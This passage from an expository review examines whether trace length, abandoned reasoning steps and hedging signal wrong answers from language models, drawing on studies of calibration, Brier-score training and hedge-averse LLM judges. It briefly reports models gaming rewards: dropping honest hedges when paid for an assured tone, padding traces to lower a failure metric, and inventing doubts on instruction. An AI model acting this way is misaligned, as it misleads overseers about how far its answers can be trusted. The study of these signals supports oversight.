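| Hard questions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
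| All questions | 78 of 100 (78%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the long traces come from hard questions.

Which row an overseer should use depends on what she has to decide. If she has a single answer and can't judge how hard the question was, she should use the bottom row, because a long trace is evidence of a hard question, and answers to hard questions are wrong more often. If she has to pick one of sixteen answers to the same question, the difficulty is the same for all of them, so she needs to know how length correlates with accuracy within a question.

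### Right and wrong answers across questions

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) a thousand questions from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general academic subjects, graduate-level expertise, olympiad mathematics and trivia. On every benchmark, the median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. These ratios pool the three models, so they may partly reflect differences in how much each model writes. The lengths of correct and incorrect traces also overlapped heavily.

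A ratio of medians doesn't show how often length would mislead someone. For that, researchers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take one correct and one incorrect answer at random. If a shorter trace counts as the better sign, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(L_{\text{correct}} < L_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(L_{\text{correct}} = L_{\text{incorrect}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means that length doesn't help to tell correct traces from incorrect ones, and 1 means that every correct trace is shorter than every incorrect one. In the *U-Space* experiments, length had an average AUROC of 0.686, so in nearly a third of pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, the incorrect trace was shorter. AUROC depends only on how the traces rank by length, and would stay the same if every trace doubled in length. An overseer therefore can't use it to judge whether 9,000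 tokens is long.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports much higher values. Althoubi asked eight models 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, eight times each. On MATH-500, the home domain of 500 mathematics problems, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929. On the other four benchmarks, pooled, it was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220.

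Length still worked on some unfamiliar problems. The highest value in the study, 0.965, came from 83 competition problems classed as outside the home domain. But the pool also includes two multiple-choice tests, on which length scored between 0.521 and 0.798, compared with 0.757 to 0.965 on the three sets of mathematics problems.

Lucky guesses explain part of the gap. One model, Gemma-3-12B, got 38.6 per cent of its usable answers right on a four-option science test. If it could reliably answer a fraction $K$ of the questions and guessed the rest at random, then $0.386 = K + 0.25(1-K)$, so $K$ is about 0.18, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in a model's output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even a signal that perfectly identified which answers were guesses would reach an AUROC of only 0.735 on this test.

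Guessing weakens every sign, though, and in six of the eight models it weakened length more than any of the three other signs compared, including how often the model's eight answers agreed. Pooling the benchmarks may have hurt length in particular, because typical trace length differs between them. Qwen3-8B averages about 16,000 tokens on one set of competition problems and 4,900 on a general knowledge test, so a trace of 9,000 tokens is short for one and long for the other.

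### Does it take reasoning training?

Siddartha Devic and colleagues argued that length becomes a useful sign only after developers train a model to reason. According to Althoubi, they measured AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models on ten benchmarks of knowledge and multiple-choice questions.

Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500. Length averaged 0.872 for the four reasoning models and 0.878 for the four others, and Gemma-3-27B, which according to the paper has had no reasoning training, had the best value. The result contradicted Althoubi's written prediction that reasoning would strengthen the link.

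Only two of the four "non-reasoning" models, the Gemma models, can be used to test whether length is informative without reasoning training. The other two are Qwen3 models that had already been through that training and were run with their reasoning mode switched off. The Gemma results are enough to refute the claim that length is informative *only* after reasoning training, but training could still make it more informative on some kinds of question.

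Althoubi attributes the difference in results to the format of the answers. On multiple-choice questions, a model without reasoning training writes about the same amount each time, so length varies too little to correlate with much. A hard competition problem takes far more writing than an easy one, whatever the model's training. Both groups may therefore have measured correctly. If this is right, much of the high AUROC on mathematics comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and someone choosing among several answers to the same problem can't count on length to be as informative.

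### Struggling and rambling

Models also differ in what makes them write at length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, collected 450 traces from each of four models on 150 problems from MATH-500, and sorted each model's traces into ten groups by length. Accuracy in some of the groups was:

| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
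| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 84.4% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the longest traces of DeepSeek-R1 and of the small model trained to imitate it. Zhai and colleagues call the relationship between length and accuracy "essentially flat" for the models that reason at length by default. That understates the variation in Qwen3, whose accuracy fell from 100 per cent in the second-shortest group to 68.9 per cent in the second-longest before it recovered. Each group has only 45 traces, and the longer groups presumably contain harder problems. The 8,192-token limit may also have cut off some of DeepSeek-R1's longest traces before they reached an answer.

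They explain this by saying that an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 is a sign that the model is having difficulty, while QwQ and Qwen3 produce unnecessary steps whether or not they are having difficulty. To support this, they took traces that had ended in a correct answer, cut each one off after its opening step, and made the model answer at once. If the answer was wrong, they restored one more step and tried again. On MATH-500, QwQ and Qwen3 could still answer correctly without the last 91 per cent of their steps on average, compared with 69 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. For QwQ and Qwen3, the opening step was enough in more than half of the traces. Even that step may not have been needed, since the model might have answered correctly with no trace at all.

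Rewarding a model only for correct answers never penalises idle steps, which is enough to let rambling persist. Zhai and colleagues also offer a proof of a stronger claim, that such a reward makes endless reasoning optimal. They assume that a problem needs $K$ successful steps and that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$. Under those assumptions, a model that keeps trying until it has $K$ successes and then stops is certain to succeed, and needs only about $K/p$ attempts on average, so endless reasoning can't be the only optimal policy.

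### The same question sixteen times

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) held difficulty fixed by comparing each model's traces on the same question. Ten reasoning models answered each question sixteen times, across 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions. For each trace, they subtracted the question's average length from the trace's length, did the same with correctness, and correlated the two differences. Suppose a model's traces on one question average 5,000 characters and ten of the sixteen are correct. A correct trace of 4,000 characters then counts as −1,000 for length and +0.375 for correctness. They dropped questions that a model always or never got right, because those can't show a relationship between length and correctness.

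Within a question, shorter traces were more often correct for most of the models, in both mathematics and science, so the question's difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between length and correctness. The link was clearest on the harder mathematics problems. On the easier ones it was mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. Randomness could also explain some of the link. For nearly all the models, the sixteen attempts at each question used four different randomness settings, and a higher setting could make traces both longer and less accurate.

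The researchers also had a language model mark which passages of each trace advanced the solution and which only checked or restated earlier work. For most models, traces with a larger share of checking and restating were less often correct, though checking would be a good sign in a technician. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics.

### Failed steps

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and checking were stand-ins for something else, namely the attempts a model makes and then abandons. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the ones on abandoned branches. The *failed-step fraction* is then

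$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}.$$

If the longer trace about the backup disk has ten steps and the model abandoned four of them, its failed-step fraction is 0.4. The shorter trace scores 0. "Failed" means only that the model gave up on the step, so Claude didn't have to know the right answer to calculate the fraction.

A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Length did not track accuracy as consistently. The failed-step fraction was also the best way to choose among answers. For each of 30 competition problems, the researchers generated 64 answers and picked the one with the lowest fraction. That answer was correct roughly 5 to 13 percentage points more often than a random pick, depending on the model. Picking the shortest trace usually helped less, and with one model it didn't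 help.

This selection experiment only shows that the fraction predicts correctness, though they describe it as evidence of causation. A doctor who picks patients without a rash will pick healthier people, even though the rash didn't make the others ill.

Their other experiment is a better test, because it changes the trace. They took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B, and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. They then had the model continue eight times from there, eight times with the failed branch deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The figures give the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

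| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so a failed attempt seems to be partly a cause of error as well as a sign of it. The attempt stays in the trace and keeps influencing the model's reasoning even after the model rejects it. By contrast, the surface features of a finished answer, such as the length of a reply about backups, don't make it false.

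The size of the effect is harder to trust. All 240 traces had ended wrong, so whatever misled the model was somewhere in them, and deleting almost any passage would have had some chance of removing it. Measuring how much harm failed branches do in particular would also require deleting ordinary passages of the same length, and trying the same edits on traces that had ended right. With DeepSeek-R1, summaries of failed branches worked nearly as well as deletion, which suggests that the details of a failed attempt mislead the model. But after GPT-oss-120B's first failed branch, a summary helped very little.

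A longer trace may do no harm if it contains no failed attempt. Braun and colleagues gave Gemma 4 two dozen easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) and put the same answer after it, checking at every length that the model would still have chosen that answer. They were testing methods of estimating a model's uncertainty, and since the answer never changed, any change in an estimate had to come from the padding. Methods that add up uncertainty over all the tokens made the model look less and less sure, and the predictable numbers diluted the estimates from methods that take an average.

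An overseer who relied on length would make the same mistake as the methods that add. The counting was added deliberately, like the lava put back by hand, and it makes a trace look as if something went wrong when nothing did. The experiment can't show that padding is harmless on difficult problems, where a model might lose track of its reasoning.

### Carrying a sign to a new model

Suppose an overseer has learned from DeepSeek-R1 that very long traces are usually wrong, and now judges answers from Qwen3. By Zhai and colleagues' figures, the likelihood ratio for a trace in the longest tenth is about 0.2 for DeepSeek-R1, so being in that group divides the odds of a correct answer by five. For Qwen3 the ratio is about 1.3, which isn't meaningful evidence either way because the group contains only seven wrong answers. If she applied DeepSeek-R1's ratio to Qwen3's longest traces, she would give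 them a 47 per cent chance of being right, when 84 per cent of them were.

Her evidence about DeepSeek-R1 was sound, but it didn't justify a conclusion about Qwen3. For that, she needs reason to think that the new model and task resemble those on which somebody tested whether longer traces are more or less likely to be correct. It isn't enough that both are called "reasoning models". It would help to know that the new model writes briefly when a problem is easy, and that the questions have a similar format and range of difficulty. Testing the new model on a few hundred questions with known answers would be better still.

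Counting failed attempts instead of measuring length may not spare her this work, because nobody has yet chosen a cut-off or likelihood ratio on one model and shown that it holds on another. Length goes with error partly because of failed attempts, and it stops doing so when a model rambles. Counting the failed attempts themselves should therefore work for rambling models too. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that the failed-step fraction pointed the same way in all ten models and both subjects. But they measured the correlation afresh for each model and subject, which shows only that its direction carries over.

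Even signs taken from inside a model can be less reliable on other benchmarks. Braun and colleagues tested *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. A simple linear probe reached average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81 on the benchmark it was trained on, but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. That drop is as large as the typical drop for length in Althoubi's study, though the models and benchmarks were different. An even simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average internal states for wrong and right answers, lost at most 0.04. Being close to the mechanism evidently isn't enough to make a sign reliable across benchmarks, because a probe can also learn the peculiarities of one benchmark.

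The measure that Braun and colleagues themselves propose needs no examples of right and wrong answers. It combines the model's average uncertainty about its next token with a reading of how far its internal state, at the end of the trace, leans towards words for doubt. Its AUROC was 0.711, only slightly better than length. Among traces of similar length, however, it still reached 0.69, so it picks up something that length doesn't. (Counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a trace are a different matter, as they largely measure its length.)

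The failed-step fraction also misses errors that don't lead to abandoned steps. A model that misreads "10 per cent over the year" as "10 per cent a month" may calculate the size of the backups without abandoning a step and wrongly tell the customer that the disk is too small. Its failed-step fraction would be zero. Rewarding models for a low fraction could create another problem, because a model can lower it by adding unnecessary steps that succeed. Ten more lines of checking would lower the fraction for the longer trace about the disk from 0.4 to 0.2, even though all four failed steps would remain.

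## Hedging by language models

Suppose the model that misreads "10 per cent over the year" tells the customer, "I'm not certain, but the disk looks too small." Should that hedge make an overseer more or less willing to accept the answer?

An informative hedge should make a reader less willing to rely on the answer. But hedging also makes an author look careful, and careful authors tend to be right more often. For example, if a contractor hedges only when she has reason to doubt herself, a client should trust her more in general but trust her hedged answers less. A reader can't tell from a single text whether its hedging is calibrated.

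Some hedges, such as the second contractor's "may well fail", weaken the claim itself. Others leave the claim at full strength and add a statement of how far to trust it, as in "I'm not sure, but the copy will fail". Most research on hedging by language models concerns this second kind, expressed either in words or as a percentage.

### A hundred answers

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

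| | Right when marked "I'm sure" | Right when marked "I'm not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Uniform hedger | (never used) | 60 of 100 |
| Decorative hedger | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

The phrase "I'm not sure" appears in 25 per cent of the selective model's correct answers and 87.5 per cent of its incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.29, so the phrase lowers the probability that an answer is right from 0.60 to 0.30. For the other two models, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.60. All three could give an overseer the same sentence about the backup disk, and she would need to know which model produced it to judge whether the hedge should lower her confidence in the answer. Psychologists likewise needed to study many witnesses to find out how well "I'm certain" predicted accuracy.

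Suppose the selective model gives a confidence of 90 per cent when it is sure and 30 per cent when it isn't, and is therefore perfectly calibrated. The uniform hedger would be perfectly calibrated too if it gave 60 per cent every time, but that figure wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to accept. The AUROC, used earlier to measure how well trace length separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.81 for the selective model's stated confidence and 0.5 for the uniform hedger's. An overseer therefore needs to check both whether the percentages are accurate and whether they differ between right and wrong answers.

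Individual mistakes prove little either way. Five of the selective model's "sure" answers are wrong, which is the number to expect if "sure" means 90 per cent.

### An internal state or a learned style

A model may hedge because of an internal state that also affects whether it answers correctly. The hedge would then be a sign of poor knowledge, much as detail can be a sign of good knowledge. Or the model may have learned from its training text that people hedge about certain subjects. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of history questions and 40 per cent of medical questions correctly, and hedges every medical answer but no history answer. Across both subjects, its hedged answers are less likely to be correct than its unhedged ones. But the hedges can't help hospital staff tell which medical answers are correct, because the model hedges all of them.

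Researchers use a method called steering to find out what produces a model's stated confidence. They measure how the model's internal activity differs between stating high and low confidence, average the difference over many questions, and add the result to the model's activity while it writes. If its stated confidence changes, that activity is a cause of the confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to small models from three families, with separate prompts to distinguish activity related to being correct from activity related to sounding confident.

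*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses steering to test whether a model works out its stated confidence only when asked for it, or evaluates its answer as soon as it has given it and retrieves that evaluation later. The experiments favour the second explanation. The stated confidence also reflected more than the probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer, so it seems to involve some assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

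That is evidence that confidence ratings, at least, are more than a matter of style. The experiment's answers were only a few tokens long, and the researchers checked that none contained words such as "maybe", so that steering couldn't simply be picking up hedging language. The experiment therefore can't show what produces a "perhaps" in the middle of a paragraph.

A model's confidence can also reflect a real internal state that is a poor guide to accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the model Gemma 3 27B just before it answered multiple-choice questions. Simple probes of its internal activity could predict 39 per cent of the variance in its stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variance in a second, calibrated measure of confidence. Much of what the probes predicted about each measure was independent of the other, which suggests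 that both measures are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. Yet the same activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence and showed no sign of using any further information about whether it was right.

### "Wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning traces contain many hedges that never reach the final answer. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) counted markers such as "wait", "actually", "hmm" and "let me reconsider" in traces from six reasoning models. It compared traces on the same problem, adjusting for trace length and for how much each model hedges in general.

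On H-ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters than right ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On Cortes, a set of problems about relations between things, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82, but the interval ran from −0.82 to 2.45, so the data are consistent with a difference in either direction. Hedging may well be informative on Cortes too, but each model made only five to eight mistakes there, too few to tell. Wrong traces on Cortes did contain more repetition than right ones.

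Even on H-ARC, this sign would be of little use to an overseer. The difference is one extra marker in about 2,300 characters. About 85 per cent of the scored H-ARC attempts were wrong, so an overseer who rejected every answer would have been right that often. A "wait" also marks a problem at one point in the trace, which the model may have solved by the end.

### Paying for an assured tone

Training can break any link between hedging and error. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus $b$ to any answer that sounds sure, whether right or wrong. The selective model can then gain $50b$ by removing all its hedges, $35b$ of it from wrong answers. It still gets 60 questions right, but all 100 answers now sound sure, so the likelihood ratio of "I'm sure" falls from 6 to 1.

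Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured how strongly automatic judges favour an assertive tone. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had a language model rewrite the better answer to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more so, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, and 351 pairs passed. Across seven reward models, the rewriting reversed 6 to 28 per cent of the verdicts that had been correct. Across eleven language models that judged by writing out a verdict, it reversed 6 to 68 per cent.

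Any rewriting would probably change some verdicts, so the lowest figures may not reflect a preference for confident wording. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was among the most resistant models. Over all the biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 288 of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance. For the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 changed from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which chance can't explain. The Skywork model was also the reward model in the length-penalty experiment, in which Lamparth and colleagues found that training made a language model overconfident only when they also penalised length.

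Rewarding only correct answers does not encourage honest hedging. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The model's stated confidence does not affect its reward, so training does not push that confidence to be accurate.

### Paying for honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* makes honesty the best policy. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let $q$ be the stated probability that an answer is correct, and let $c$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is $(q-c)^2$. If the answer's true probability of being correct is $p$, the expected penalty is

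$$E\big[(q-c)^2\big] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. So the expected penalty is smallest when the stated probability equals the true one. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model says "60 per cent", 0.33 if it says "90 per cent", and 0.40 if it says "100 per cent".

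Squaring the distance between $q$ and $c$ matters because the unsquared distance would reward exaggeration. If an answer had a 60 per cent chance of being correct, the model's average penalty would be 0.48 for saying "60 per cent" but only 0.40 for saying "100 per cent".

The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. The selective model, which uses 90 and 30 per cent, has an average penalty of 0.15. The uniform hedger, which gives every answer 60 per cent, has a penalty of 0.24. If the decorative hedger used the selective model's percentages, its penalty would be 0.33, because its figures would be neither accurate nor informative.

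However, a model can avoid the Brier penalty altogether by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the usual reward for being correct:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

If the model states its true probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, while an honest answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average.

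Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic rule penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If that penalty replaced the Brier score, the honest 60 per cent answer would earn about −0.07 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

### What the reward achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They left out one of the two relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on more questions of this type and on six unfamiliar sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

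The table uses *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

| | Before training | Reward for correctness | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC of confidence, training task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
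| Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC of confidence, unfamiliar tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was right 63 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to the share of answers it got wrong. This would result if it expressed complete certainty in every answer, and its results on the unfamiliar tasks show the same pattern. Its confidence was therefore no evidence that an answer was correct.

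On the training task, the Brier reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But the fall in calibration error overstates how useful the hedging was. A model that always gave its confidence as 62 per cent would have had almost no calibration error and an average Brier penalty of about 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the model learning how often it was right overall, though its AUROC of 0.69 shows that it also learned something about which answers were right.

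On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was almost unchanged, but the calibration error was seven times as large. A higher percentage from the model was still a sign that the answer was more likely to be right, but the percentages were no longer reliable estimates of that likelihood. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the model's confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar tasks, with the AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high on such tasks, and that the model sometimes gives high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

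Another version of the mathematics training first showed the model 500 examples of how to discuss its uncertainty. On unfamiliar tasks, the model was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.18, but its accuracy fell from 47.8 per cent before training to 43.8 per cent. Better calibration can therefore come with worse answers, and reporting only the calibration error would hide the drop in accuracy.

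Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from writing about uncertainty before stating a confidence. Such writing alone evidently does little to make confidence accurate. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write an analysis of its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to leave the analysis out.

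The later *RL-ARC* (2026) combines the same two rewards and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. The entropy reward ties stated confidence more directly to the model's own uncertainty than a single verdict of right or wrong can. But a model with a firm misconception would have low entropy, so it could still learn to state the misconception confidently.

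### Judges who mark down doubt

A model trained to hedge honestly may get lower marks when other language models judge its answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each judge had a reference answer and only had to check whether the two agreed. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of one model's correct answers when they were unhedged, and 73.7 per cent after phrases such as "I'm not sure" were added. For the much smaller Llama-3-8B, acceptance fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, and accepted slightly more of these answers when they were hedged.

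Hedges barely affected human judges given the same task. On a sample of 100 answers, the judges were right 87.3 per cent of the time without hedges and 87.0 per cent with them. They had good reason to ignore the hedges, because once they had the reference answer, the hedges gave no further evidence of whether an answer was correct.

Some of the added phrases may have done more than express doubt. One answer in the benchmark begins, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might reasonably count that as declining to answer. That can't explain the results when judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3 per cent of the time when neither answer had a hedge, and 88.3 per cent when only the correct one did. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 46.8 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The judges had no reference answer in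 these comparisons, and a judge who can't check the content may reasonably give a hedge some weight. But the researchers had added the hedges regardless of whether the answer was right, so giving them any weight could only make the judges less accurate.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6 per cent of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced this to 22.8 per cent. All these judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less affected. Zhou and colleagues more recently tested stronger models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and still found that an assertive tone had some effect.

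Hedging can also count against people. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had language models score answers from job interviews. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. All the models scored the confident style higher, and attempts to correct this narrowed the gap for some models but widened it for others. A confident manner may suit some jobs, but for a job such as managing backups, a candidate who admits what she doesn't know may be the better choice.

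### How people read a model's confidence

People without a reference answer respond to hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants saw questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and were asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to judge for themselves.

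Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC about 0.6). The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they gave to possible answers, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about accuracy that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

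In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the model's answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether it came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted the answer less when the wording was less certain and more when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and the statement of certainty. When an overseer gets a long, hedged answer, its length may therefore offset some of the hedge's warning.

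The model in this experiment hedged because the researchers told it to, and it sometimes invented doubts to justify the hedges. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. But because it had been told to express low confidence, it added that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", even though carts that are stuck together must move in the same direction. A reader could not have known that the doubt came from an instruction.

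Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgements where it already did, such as when the model said "I am not sure" and its internal confidence was low. In this subset, people's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though still not as good as the models' internal confidence. The researchers chose the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence using the same data, but they report that the exact boundaries made little difference.

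The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They were better able to tell when to doubt the model, but usually didn't know what to answer instead. An overseer who can reject an answer or send it to someone else would benefit more.

### Symptom or planted

A hedge that someone deliberately adds to an answer can still be legitimate evidence about its correctness if the wording is matched to the model's internal confidence. Training with the Brier score also produces hedges by rewarding them, but a hedge increases the reward only if the answer is more likely to be wrong. This encourages the model to base its hedges on whatever internal signs of error it has.

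A company might tell its model to begin every medical answer with "I may be mistaken", or a reward model might give higher scores to answers with a modest tone. The model would then hedge whether or not it was likely to be wrong, so its hedges would not be evidence of error, even if they were polite or legally prudent. A hedge is evidence that an answer may be wrong only if the model's ignorance helped cause the hedge.

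Someone with access to the model can test this by asking it a question with the relevant paragraph supplied and again with the paragraph removed, as Damani and colleagues did with their training questions. Hedges that are symptoms should become more frequent when the paragraph is missing. Another test is to tell the model to write more formally or more briefly. If most of the hedges then disappear while accuracy stays the same, they were largely a matter of style.

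An overseer who can't run such tests needs a record of past answers from the same version of the model to the kind of question she has to judge. The record should show any hedge or percentage in each answer and whether the answer was right. It must include answers without hedges, because if she knows only that 60 per cent of hedged answers were right, she can't tell whether they are less reliable than the others. If the questions cover several subjects, she should examine each subject separately, or she may mistake a habit of hedging about medicine for a sign of error.

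Even a short record of hedged answers can be useful. If 15 of 50 hedged answers were right, the true rate is probably between about 17 and 43 per cent, which is enough to distinguish the selective model from one whose hedged answers are right 60 per cent of the time. Estimating the rate to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 320 hedged answers.
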